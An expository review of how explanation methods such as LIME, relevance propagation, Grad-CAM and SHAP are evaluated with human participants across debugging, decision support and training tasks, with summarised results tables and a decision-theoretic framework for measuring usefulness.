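An explanation method that does well at one task can do poorly at another. In one comparison, LIME was the best of nine methods at conveying what a text classifier had predicted, but it did no better than random words when people had to decide cases the classifier was unsure about. It is hard to show that the use itself makes the difference, because few studies keep the methods fixed while changing the task, and some of those also change the data, the model or the display.

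### Nine methods, three tasks

In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) used convolutional neural networks, which detect informative groups of two to four neighbouring words. One network labelled Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, with an F1 score of 0.90. Another sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics, with an F1 score of 0.94.

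The study compared seven explanation methods and two random baselines. LIME picked single words. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT each came in two versions, one for single words and one for word groups. The other two methods, both new, picked word groups. Grad-CAM-Text uses gradients to find the groups that most affected the prediction. The decision-tree method trains simple trees to imitate the network and lists the groups the trees rely on. The baselines picked words or word groups at random.

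People used the explanations for three tasks:

- **Choosing a model:** They saw a text with highlights from two networks that had predicted the same class, one of them deliberately made worse. They chose the more reasonable network.
- **Guessing the class:** They saw only the top three words or word groups behind a confident prediction and guessed the class. An answer counted as right if it matched the network's prediction, even when the network was wrong.
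- **Settling uncertain cases:** They saw a prediction with a probability below 0.7, the top three pieces of evidence for it and the top three against it, but not the text. They had to guess the true class.

Choosing a model is a simple form of debugging, guessing the class is close to forward simulation, and deciding uncertain cases resembles decision support. None of the three tasks tests human training.

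Each task used 100 reviews and 100 abstracts, half of which the network had misclassified. The reviews went to 367 Mechanical Turk workers, with three answering each question. The abstracts required some subject knowledge, so they went to 121 graduates and postgraduate students, with one answering each question.

Confident answers scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, while hesitant answers scored 0.5 or −0.5. "No preference" scored 0, though people settling uncertain cases did not have that option. A method's score is the average, so 70 confident right answers and 30 confident wrong ones would give 0.40.

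A score of zero means different things in different tasks. For the abstracts, which had three classes, confident random guessing would average −0.33. In uncertain cases, someone who always followed the network with the same confidence would score zero, because the network was right half the time.

| Method | Choosing a model: reviews | Choosing a model: abstracts | Guessing the class: reviews | Guessing the class: abstracts | Uncertain cases: reviews | Uncertain cases: abstracts |
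|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Random word groups | 0.02 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| LIME, words | −0.02 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, words | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.26 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Relevance propagation, word groups | −0.07 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| DeepLIFT, words | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
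| DeepLIFT, word groups | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Decision trees | −0.05 | −0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.10 | −0.11 |

LIME was best for guessing the class and worked almost as well when the network was wrong as when it was right. Relevance propagation over word groups was middling at that task but had the highest score for uncertain abstracts.

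No method clearly beat the random baselines at helping people identify the worse review network, and agreement between workers was barely above chance. Ribeiro and colleagues had more success with a similar task, but their faulty newsgroup classifier relied on obviously irrelevant words. The worse review network had only stopped training too early, so it may have had no single pattern of errors for people to spot. The worse abstract network had trained on narrow topics, such as quantum physics for the whole of physics. Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT over word groups helped people identify it when both networks were right (0.24 and 0.22), but not when both were wrong.

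Presentation also influenced these choices. People tended to prefer the network with more pieces of evidence, which disadvantaged the decision trees because they usually listed fewer. Some participants marked a network down for oddly cut fragments.

### Why LIME's strength did not carry over

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME did well at guessing the class because it looks for words whose removal lowers the probability of the predicted class. If the network is accurate, such words tend to be related to that class in meaning. But LIME finds convincing evidence for the other classes in the same way. In an uncertain case, people therefore see two persuasive lists and may choose wrongly, especially since single words come without context. For one kitchen utensil, LIME listed "comfortably" as evidence of a positive review, although the reviewer had written that the handles did not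 fit comfortably. (The review was in fact positive, so the misleading word pointed to the right answer.)

Relevance propagation separates the classes less cleanly, but this matters less when people can interpret the evidence themselves. The network predicted that one abstract was probably about physics and gave computer science a probability of only 0.07. Relevance propagation listed "armed bandit settings with", "the Wasserstein distance" and "derive policy gradients" as evidence. A participant recognised these phrases as computer science and confidently gave the right answer.

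That example is not typical of the results. On uncertain abstracts that the network had misclassified, relevance propagation over word groups scored −0.26, about the same as random word groups at −0.25. Its advantage over random groups came from abstracts the network had classified correctly, where it scored 0.60 and they scored 0.29. The method seems to have helped people confirm correct predictions more than fix wrong ones.

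The display also changed with the method. When relevance propagation picked single words, as LIME did, it scored slightly below LIME on uncertain cases for both kinds of text. The reversal appears only when relevance propagation picks word groups and LIME picks single words, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did not test LIME with word groups. Part of the apparent difference between methods may come from presentation, as with the colours in Lai, Liu and Tan's comparison of LIME and attention.

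### Do the rankings really differ?

Spearman's rank correlation measures how far two rankings agree, and it is negative when they tend to be opposed. If $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ the number of methods, then

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For the abstracts, LIME ranked first of the seven real methods at guessing the class and fourth at settling uncertain cases. Relevance propagation over word groups went from fourth to first, and the decision trees went from third to seventh. The squared differences in rank for all seven methods add up to 40.5, so the rank correlation between the two uses is 1 − 243/336, or about 0.28.

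Seven methods are too few to tell whether the correlation of 0.28 reflects even weak agreement. A correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, and 0.28 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.6 to 0.85. The seven are also not independent, because two of the methods appear twice in different versions.

Comparing each task with itself on the other kind of text is more informative.

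| Rankings compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Guessing the class, reviews and abstracts | 0.99 |
| Uncertain cases, reviews and abstracts | 0.24 |
| Choosing a model, reviews and abstracts | −0.12 |
| Guessing the class and uncertain cases, abstracts | 0.28 |
| Guessing the class and uncertain cases, reviews | 0.45 |

The methods ranked almost identically on reviews and abstracts when the task was guessing the class. For uncertain cases, the reviews and abstracts rankings agreed less with each other than with the rankings for guessing the class. The scores for uncertain cases were close enough that chance could have produced much of their order. With 100 answers per method, the standard error of a difference between two scores could be as large as 0.14, and relevance propagation led LIME by only 0.19 on the abstracts.

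The study is therefore better evidence that LIME lost its advantage than that another method gained one. LIME beat random words by 0.63 at guessing the class, for both kinds of text. In uncertain cases, it trailed them by 0.03. A researcher who tested only class guessing would have greatly overestimated LIME's value in uncertain cases.

The tasks were also simplified. Someone settling an uncertain case would normally read the text, and might then gain little from either method. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni did not test attention scores.

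### Wolves, leaves and foxes

Researchers have seldom repeated this kind of comparison. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 study typical of recent work on text, scored three attribution methods on four properties. It found none that was best on all four and left usefulness in different applications to later research. SimEvals, which replaces people with trained models, covers three uses. The closest later study with people used images.

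Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested six attribution methods in three situations:

- **Detecting a bias:** A network told huskies from wolves by the background, much like the one Ribeiro and colleagues had built.
- **Learning a strategy:** A network told apart two plant families by their leaves, which laypeople cannot easily do.
- **Understanding failures:** A network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

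They recruited 1,150 people and analysed the answers of the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 for each method in each situation. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and highlights, then predicted its output for seven new images without highlights. A comparison group never saw highlights, and a control group saw highlights of eye-catching areas that were unrelated to the network.

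The scores below are people's accuracy divided by the comparison group's, so anything above 1 is an improvement. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions, and occlusion here blanks out patches of the image instead of words.

| Highlights | Detecting a bias | Learning a strategy | Understanding failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
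| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Plain gradients were among the worst methods for detecting the bias and tied for best on the leaves. The rank correlation between the methods' results in the two situations is about −0.1. Grad-CAM led plain gradients by about 17 percentage points for the biased network and trailed them by about 2 for the leaves. A change that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two-point deficit could be. Only SmoothGrad was significantly better than no highlights in both situations.

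Colin and colleagues suspect that the size of the relevant feature explains why the best method changed. The biased network used the background, which broad highlights show well, whereas plain gradients break a large area into scattered dots. The leaf network apparently relied on veins or the edge of the leaf, which broad highlights blur. If that is right, the size of the feature determined the best method, and the use mattered only because the researchers paired each use with different images. Plain gradients might work better for a biased network that relied on a small feature, such as a watermark.

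No method significantly helped with the two classes of fox. Highlights show which parts of an image a network used but not what it detected there, and the highlighted parts of the two foxes looked much alike. Colin and colleagues found that highlights helped less when the important regions of the two classes were more similar.

Colin and colleagues used forward simulation in all three situations, asking people to predict the network's answers. Their leaf experiment comes close to human training because it removed the highlights before the test, but it didn't measure whether people could identify leaves themselves. The images and the network also changed between situations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni instead changed the task and kept the texts of each kind comparable. Neither study fully separates the effect of the use from the effects of other differences.

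Colin and colleagues also found a weak and, if anything, negative relationship between faithfulness scores and usefulness. For text, Lai, Cai and Tan cite a more encouraging 2018 result from Dong Nguyen, in which scores on a word-deletion test correlated moderately with how well crowd workers inferred a model's predictions.

### Which explanations do people prefer?

People's preferences also vary with the kind of data. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) showed 455 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which was better, collecting 4,970 choices. When the model predicted the sentiment of tweets, workers chose LIME in 70.4% of the pairs that included it, SHAP in 59.9%, similar training examples in 43.7% and Anchor's short rules in 25.8%. They preferred similar examples by a wide margin for images (89.6%), heartbeat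 recordings (84.8%) and spoken words (70.9%).

Jeyakumar and colleagues suggest that LIME's labelled words matched people's intuitions about sentiment, while the most similar training tweets could seem unrelated. Similar training images often showed the same kind of object in the same position. These results are a reason not to assume that a ranking of methods for images also holds for text. The study does not compare uses, because workers only stated which explanations they preferred.

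Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS raised this objection before the paper appeared (NeurIPS, 2020). One argued that the study measured which explanations people agreed with, and recommended asking participants to guess the model's prediction with and without explanations. Another wondered whether different colours or a higher resolution would have changed the ranking.

Preferences can vary even within one task. In an image recognition survey described in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), one method was the clear favorite for zebras, pandas and tigers, but respondents preferred another for bison. The paper concludes that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not enough, and *Position* (2026) calls for measuring task performance instead.

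### The favourite can be the least helpful

Two experiments on text compared the same methods by people's ratings and by how well people predicted a model's output. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, recruited 36 students with a background in computer science. The students studied a detector's decisions on one set of documents and predicted its output for a second set. They then saw explanations for the first set and predicted the detector's output for the second set again.

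| Method | Accuracy before explanations | Accuracy after | "Helpful" rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.51 |

Students rated LIME highest on all three questions about usefulness, but it was the only method that made them significantly worse (p = 0.006). The gains with SHAP and Anchor could be due to chance. Each student saw one method, so there were probably about a dozen people per method, and one person's answers are not independent. The displays also differed, because LIME showed ten words and SHAP scored every word. Schoenegger and colleagues advise against showing these explanations to untrained users. They think the explanations may help with inspecting a model or dataset, but they did not test this.

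*Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (Böck, Slijepčević and Zeppelzauer, 2024) tested integrated gradients, LIME and GlobEnc with participants who tried to predict how BERT had labelled YouTube comments. GlobEnc is attention-based, but it combines attention across layers with other parts of BERT's computation, unlike the raw attention that Lai, Liu and Tan displayed. All three methods raised participants' accuracy by at least 12.9 percentage points over the text alone. Integrated gradients did 2.9 points better than LIME and GlobEnc, which tied. But LIME received the highest average rating on all five criteria, including trustworthiness and helpfulness, and GlobEnc the lowest.

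The prediction test used only five comments, all of which BERT had labelled correctly, so a lead of 2.9 points means little. Everyone also saw the comments without explanations first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Böck and colleagues used the same colours for every method in the prediction test but each method's original design for the ratings. GlobEnc therefore tied with LIME when the displays matched and received its low ratings when they differed.

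In a further experiment, reported in *Evaluating self-attention interpretability through human-grounded experimental protocol* (2023), people labelled reviews with similar speed and accuracy whether the explanation came from an attention-based method, LIME or SHAP. None of these experiments tested attention in all three uses (debugging, decision support and human training), so nobody yet knows whether its rank relative to LIME depends on the use.

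## How can usefulness be defined so that different uses can be compared?

Researchers can compare different uses by treating each one as a decision with a score, then measuring how much of the possible improvement in that score people achieve with an explanation. In Lai and Tan's experiment, people who saw only the model's prediction scored lower than the model, and adding a heatmap closed about 42% of that gap. This figure depends on an estimate of the best attainable score, and it does not distinguish better judgement from more frequent copying of the model.

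Lai and Tan observed in 2019 that researchers had no principled way to compare tasks such as spotting fake reviews, setting bail and diagnosing disease. Jessica Hullman argued in a 2024 blog post, *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making*, that many experiments ranking explanation methods reveal little because they define the decision too loosely. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Hullman, Guo and Ustun, 2025) then proposed a definition from decision theory, in which an explanation is useful to the extent that it improves results in a specified task. The version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026) distinguishes three measures of that improvement.

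### What defines a task

A task has four parts:

- **States:** the possible facts that the person is unsure about, such as whether a hotel review is genuine or fake.
- **Actions:** the choices open to the person, here calling the review genuine or fake.
- **Utility:** a score $u(a,s)$ for taking action $a$ when the true state is $s$. The simplest choice is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
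- **Prior:** the probability of each state before the person sees anything. In the hotel dataset, it is one half for each kind of review.

The utility determines which decision is best. In one example from Hullman and colleagues, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 0 if the patient has the disease and −100 if not, while not ordering one always scores −10. If the probability of disease is $p$, a biopsy has an expected score of −100(1 − $p$), so it is better only when $p$ is above 0.9. When $p$ is 0.8, the physician should not order one, but a researcher who scored the decision by accuracy would count that as a mistake.

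People can make the best choice only if they know how it will be scored. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman points out that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and then analyse the answers with a different one. She recommends telling participants the possible states, the available actions, the scoring rule and the prior probability of each state. For example, the student who called fewer than 12% of Ott and colleagues' reviews fake might have chosen differently if told what share were fake.

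### The best attainable score

The framework compares people with an ideal reasoner, who knows how often everything a person might see goes with each state and always picks the action with the highest expected utility. Without any information about the case, the ideal reasoner scores $R_\varnothing$. With a signal $V$, such as a model's prediction, the score is $R_V$:

$$R_\varnothing=\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\bigr],\qquad R_V=\mathbb{E}_v\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

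For the hotel reviews, $R_\varnothing$ is 0.50, because either answer is right half the time. If a model is right 87% of the time on both kinds of review, following it scores 0.87, so its prediction is worth 0.37 to an ideal reasoner. People shown each review with only the model's prediction scored 0.619, about a third of the way from 0.50 to 0.87. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information the same way and notes that people may fall short because they misread a recommendation or give it too much or too little weight.

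Let $X$ be the text, $Z$ the explanation and $A^H$ the decisions that people make unaided. $B$ is people's average score with the explanation and $B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ their average without it. The three measures are then:

| Value of an explanation | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical | $R_X-R_\varnothing$ | The most that anyone could gain by making full use of the text |
| Human-complementary | $R_X-R_{A^H}$ | The part of that gain still available after taking people's unaided decisions into account |
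| Behavioural | $B-B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ | The change in people's average score caused by giving them the explanation |

The theoretical value depends only on the task, so it is the same for LIME and attention. Hullman and colleagues also calculate $R_Z-R_\varnothing$, the gain from seeing the explanation without the text, to distinguish methods before running an experiment. The corresponding measure that accounts for people's existing knowledge is $R_{A^H\cup Z}-R_{A^H}$, the gain from adding the explanation to their unaided decisions.

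$R_{A^H}$ is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees only people's decisions, so it can differ from people's accuracy. If people called nearly every fake review genuine and nearly every genuine one fake, their accuracy would be close to 0, but an ideal reasoner could reverse their answers and score close to 1.

People may also know things that the model's input leaves out, such as what a doctor learned by examining the patient. Hullman and colleagues therefore check whether adding people's decisions to the input improves the ideal reasoner's score. If it does, they use the higher score as the ceiling.

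Estimating $R_X$ for text is difficult because nearly every review occurs only once. A reasoner who had memorised the labels would score 100% on the known reviews but might do badly on new ones. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar texts, find the best answer for each group in one part of the data, and accept the grouping only if the score falls by less than one percentage point on the rest. They say participants should also see the grouped versions, or the estimate may no longer be an upper limit. Lai and Tan's participants read the original reviews, so Hullman and colleagues' upper limit for that experiment is only approximate.

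### Applying the three values to earlier experiments

For the hotel reviews, Hullman and colleagues estimate that people's unaided decisions contained only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so an explanation could add a lot. Adding the heatmap to the prediction had a behavioural value of 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.13), and adding similar examples had a value of 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11). The main text calls the heatmaps LIME explanations, but according to the appendix they mark the words with the largest SVM weights, as Lai and Tan's did, so these figures are not evidence about LIME.

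Even the random heatmap had a behavioural value of 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10), so a positive value does not show that an explanation contained anything useful.

In Bansal and colleagues' beer and book reviews, the explanations offered almost no information beyond what people's decisions already contained, except for one-sided highlights on the book reviews. The behavioural values ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. Hullman and colleagues recommend first testing some people without explanations, then choosing the explanations that would add most to their decisions. This screening would require few resources, but they developed it using experiments whose results were already known.

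Hullman and colleagues also analysed chest X-rays, with heart dysfunction as the state. Full use of the images could have raised the score of the decisions in the radiologists' reports by about 0.12, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1. LIME, SHAP and examples of similar past cases each supplied little of that gain. Hullman and colleagues derived the decisions by applying a set of rules to the reports, so the result is an illustration, not a test of how doctors use these explanations.

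### The three uses as tasks

Decision support, human training and debugging can all take this form. Debugging has two versions, because finding a fault is different from repairing it.

| Use | State | Action | Utility | When the person sees the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Whether this review is fake | Call it genuine or fake | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | While judging the review |
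| Human training | Whether each of a set of new reviews is fake | Call each one genuine or fake | Share of reviews judged correctly | During practice, before the new reviews appear |
| Debugging: finding a fault | Which fault the model has, if any | Name a fault or approve the model | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | While inspecting the model, before release |
| Debugging: repair | The true labels of future reviews | Choose a repaired model | The repaired model's accuracy on those reviews | While inspecting the model, before the test |

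Human training and decision support can have the same states, actions and utility. They differ only in when the person has the explanation. A trained person no longer has it when making the decision, so any benefit depends on what that person remembers.

Hullman and colleagues describe a version of both debugging tasks in a related case, where a developer wants to know which concepts a model has learned. They say a researcher could reward either naming the concepts or later improving the model, and they consider improvement the more convincing evidence of real value. In the fake-review task, repair is also measured in the same unit as the other two uses, the share of reviews labelled correctly.

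### Why an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner

Suppose that an explanation $Z$ is calculated from the text $X$ and the model's prediction $\hat{Y}$. Hullman and colleagues prove that it cannot improve the ideal reasoner's score:

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

Having the explanation cannot lower the score, because the ideal reasoner can ignore it. It cannot raise the score either, because anyone who has the text and the prediction, and knows how the explanation follows from them, can work the explanation out. Any decision rule that uses the explanation can therefore be rewritten to use only the text and the prediction. This is a case of a theorem David Blackwell proved in the 1950s, that processing a signal cannot make it more useful for any decision. The prediction also adds nothing, because it is itself calculated from the text.

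LIME deletes words at random, so the text and the prediction do not fully determine its explanation. The conclusion still holds because the random deletions are unrelated to whether the review is fake.

People can gain from an explanation because they are not ideal reasoners. Hullman and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Someone may be unable to draw the right conclusion from a long review but find it easier from ten highlighted words. Someone else may judge the evidence correctly but choose badly, and use the highlights to check whether the prediction rests on sensible words. Both need some prior knowledge, because a person who knows nothing about how words relate to fake reviews, or about how good the model is, has no basis for judging the highlights. Lai and Tan's participants, who were right 51.1% of the time unaided, were close to that position.

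The proposition's assumption is stronger than it looks. The Wikipedia passage that a search engine retrieves for a quiz question is also determined by the question, so by the same argument it adds nothing, even if it contains the answer, because the ideal reasoner already knows the answer to every question. The passages helped Feng and Boyd-Graber's players because the players did not already know every answer.

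The same assumption leaves human training without a purpose, because an ideal reasoner already knows how words relate to labels. A real learner may have seen only ten labelled reviews, while Lai and Tan's SVM learned from 1,280. Explanations of that model can teach the learner new patterns, drawn from reviews they have never read.

### When the model itself is unknown

In debugging, the proposition fails for a more basic reason. Suppose a developer knows that a classifier is one of two models, each equally likely. One is sound, and the other treats "movie" as a sign of a positive review. Both label the sentence "a delightful movie" positive, so the text and the prediction cannot distinguish them, and the developer can do no better than guess. LIME examines the model as well as the text. If it highlighted "movie" for the faulty model 80% of the time and for the sound one 10% of the time, the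 developer could go by the highlight and be right 85% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

A developer who can run the model without limit could get the same information without LIME, by deleting "movie" and other words and watching the output. So whether an explanation gives the developer new information depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have already seen, and a fair test has to hold that constant.

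In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules. Each rule used one to four of the ten facts in the input. A pair of larger language models then saw ten of a copy's decisions, worked out a rule and used it to predict other decisions by the same copy. In some trials, they also received one tool's output for the same ten cases.

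Gradient-based scores improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points when the copies had not learned to explain themselves or had learned to give false reasons. Several other tools that read the model's internal calculations, including sparse autoencoders, did not reliably help. When the copies had learned to state their true rule, asking them for it worked at least as well as any internal tool.

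Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the decisions already seen, $E$ any reason the model gives and $W$ the tool's output. For an ideal predictor,

$$\text{gain in accuracy}\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,E,X)}$$

where $I$ is the conditional mutual information, the amount by which $W$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has the rest. If $I$ is zero, the tool adds nothing, much as in Hullman and colleagues' proposition. An $I$ of 0.005 nats (about 0.007 bits) allows a gain of at most 5 percentage points. The investigators in the experiment were not ideal predictors, so part of their gain may have come from a clearer view of the ten decisions and not from new information.

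Even new information about a model may say little about how it behaves elsewhere. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, start from the set of all functions that the model might be. The prediction for one input $x_0$ leaves only the functions that agree with it, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation leaves those that also have the same explanation, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. They call an explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex:

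$$\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}})<\mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}),\qquad \mathcal{R}_n(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{g\in\mathcal{F}}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is +1 or −1 at random, so the Rademacher complexity $\mathcal{R}_n$ measures how well some function in the set can match random labels on $n$ inputs. An explanation is not informative if it rules out a few odd functions but leaves the set just as flexible.

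| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | A function with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Short rule with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |

Gradients are uninformative because a function can have the required slope at $x_0$ and behave in any way a tiny distance away. SHAP averages the model's output over many inputs, but a deep enough tree can match the SHAP values and still fit any labels elsewhere. Short rules without exceptions are informative for trees of any depth because they give the model's output over a whole region.

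An explanation's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what the developer already knows. In the "movie" example there were only two possible models, so one highlight could be almost enough to tell which it was. A developer who does not know which faults are possible has many more possibilities to distinguish. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that explanations failed when users did not know the planted cue in advance.

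Günther and colleagues add that their negative results still hold if a developer sees many such explanations, and that the results apply to developers debugging their own models. But they proved the results for numerical inputs and did not examine text. Their definition also does not account for how likely each function is, so a developer with good reason to think that wildly irregular functions are rare could learn something from an explanation that is uninformative by that definition.

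### The share of the attainable gain

Hullman and colleagues recommend comparing the behavioural value with the theoretical and human-complementary values. A simple version for finished experiments divides the gain from an explanation by the gain that was still possible. If $C$ is the ceiling, the share is

$$G=\frac{B-B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}}{C-B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}}$$

In Lai and Tan's experiment, people were right 61.9% of the time when they saw only the model's prediction and 72.5% of the time when they also saw the heatmap. The model was right 87.0% of the time. The heatmap raised people's accuracy by 10.6 of the 25.1 points needed to match the model, so $G$ is 42%.

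The share has no unit, so a researcher can count reviews, faults or dollars. Multiplying every score by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, leaves it unchanged. In an invented example, people repair a faulty model to 70% accuracy without explanations and 76% with them, while a model trained without the fault reaches 88%. Explanations raised accuracy by 6 of a possible 18 points, or 33%. A researcher could then say that explanations achieved somewhat less of their potential in debugging than in decision support.

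### Where the share misleads

The choice of ceiling matters a lot. Using the SVM's accuracy as the ceiling assumes that nobody can do better than the SVM, but BERT classified 90.9% of reviews correctly in Lai, Liu and Tan's later experiments. Hullman and colleagues' rough estimates imply a ceiling close to 100%.

| Ceiling | Possible gain | Share achieved with the heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 87.0% (the SVM) | 25.1 points | 42% |
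| 90.9% (BERT) | 29.0 points | 37% |
| 100% | 38.1 points | 28% |

The result also depends on the starting point. Without the prediction on the screen, the heatmap raised accuracy from 51.1% to 57.6%, which closed 18% of the gap to the SVM, compared with 42% when the prediction was shown.

A high share does not prove that an explanation is good. The random heatmap achieved 29%, and a sentence stating the model's accuracy achieved 51%. A display that persuaded everyone to copy the model would achieve 100%, even though nobody would have judged the reviews themselves. Researchers should therefore also report the share for a random heatmap and how often people followed the model's right and wrong predictions.

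The model's accuracy can serve as the ceiling only if the model outperforms the people it advises. On Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews, the model scored 84%, while people scored 89% with its prediction and confidence and 88% when they also saw one-sided highlights. The formula gives the highlights (88 − 89)/(84 − 89), or +20%, even though accuracy was slightly lower with them. The share is also unstable if people are already close to the true ceiling, because a small change in accuracy is divided by a small gap.

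The share is imprecise even when the gap is large. The confidence interval for the heatmap's behavioural value is 0.07 to 0.13, which gives a share of roughly 28% to 52% when the SVM is the ceiling.

Sometimes people start below $R_\varnothing$, the score of someone who knows only the prior. Amarasinghe and colleagues' fraud analysts were less accurate than they would have been by approving every payment, so telling them that fraud is rare might have raised their accuracy more than any explanation. Hullman and colleagues regard such results as a sign of a badly designed task, and the flaw in this task is that it uses accuracy as the utility.

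The same share can also be worth more in one use than in another. Closing 42% of a gap in cancer diagnosis would matter far more than closing 42% of a gap in spotting fake reviews. The share measures how much of its potential benefit an explanation achieves in a given use, so researchers should report it next to the raw gain.

### An experiment that crosses methods with uses

To learn whether the best method changes with the use, researchers would have to vary the method and the use while keeping everything else the same. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) partly did this. Its 340 participants saw explanations as feature weights, rules or both, and either predicted a model's output or reasoned about how changes to the input would alter it. However, both tasks test understanding of a model, and neither is debugging, decision support or human training.

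A fuller experiment could train one text classifier and plant a rare fault in it, such as reliance on a word that occurs in only one class. Each participant would be assigned at random to one use and one of four displays:

- **No explanation:** the text and the model's prediction.
- **Random highlights:** the same, with ten words chosen at random.
- **LIME:** the same, with LIME's ten most important words.
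- **Attention:** the same, with the ten words that have the highest attention scores.

All the highlights should have one colour, with signs tested as a separate factor.

People in the decision-support groups would judge test texts with the display in view. Those in the training groups would practise on ten other texts with the correct answers, then judge the test texts without help. Those in the debugging groups would inspect a sample of texts and mark words that the model should ignore. A program would then retrain the model and run it on the test texts.

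In all three uses, the outcome is then whether a person or a repaired model labels each test text correctly. The texts should come from a task that people do moderately well, which rules out the fake hotel reviews.

Each use needs its own ceiling. For debugging, it is the accuracy of a model trained without the planted fault. For decision support and training, researchers can use the most accurate classifier available for the texts, as long as it outperforms the participants. They can then rescale the scores so that 0 is the average without an explanation and 1 is the ceiling, and fit a model such as

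$$g_{ij}=\alpha_u+\beta_m+\gamma_{mu}+a_i+t_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $g_{ij}$ is the rescaled score for person $i$ on text $j$, with method $m$ in use $u$. The terms $a_i$ and $t_j$ allow for differences between people and between texts, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining noise. The average effect of a method is $\beta_m$. The quantity of interest is the interaction $\gamma_{mu}$, which shows how far a method does better or worse in one use than its average would suggest.

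For two methods and two uses, the interaction is the difference between the methods in one use minus their difference in the other. Suppose LIME achieves 40% of the attainable gain in decision support and attention achieves 25%, while in training LIME achieves 15% and attention 20%. LIME leads by 15 points in decision support and trails by 5 in training, so the interaction is 15 − (−5) = 20 points.

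An interaction matters most when it reverses the order of the methods, as it does here. If LIME led by 15 points in one use and by 5 in the other, a developer would choose LIME for both. A reversal is also more robust than the size of an interaction, because a wrong ceiling rescales all the scores for a use. This can create or hide a difference in the size of LIME's lead, but it cannot change which method leads.

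The rescaling does not make the experiment more sensitive, because it increases differences and sampling noise by the same factor. For example, when accuracy can still rise by 25 points, a 5-point difference in accuracy becomes a 20-point difference in the share of that possible gain.

### Counting people's time

Explanations also take time to read, and two equally accurate methods can differ in speed. In a debugging experiment in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), people took 12.93 seconds per item with examples chosen to be more representative and 15.68 seconds with ordinary nearest neighbours.

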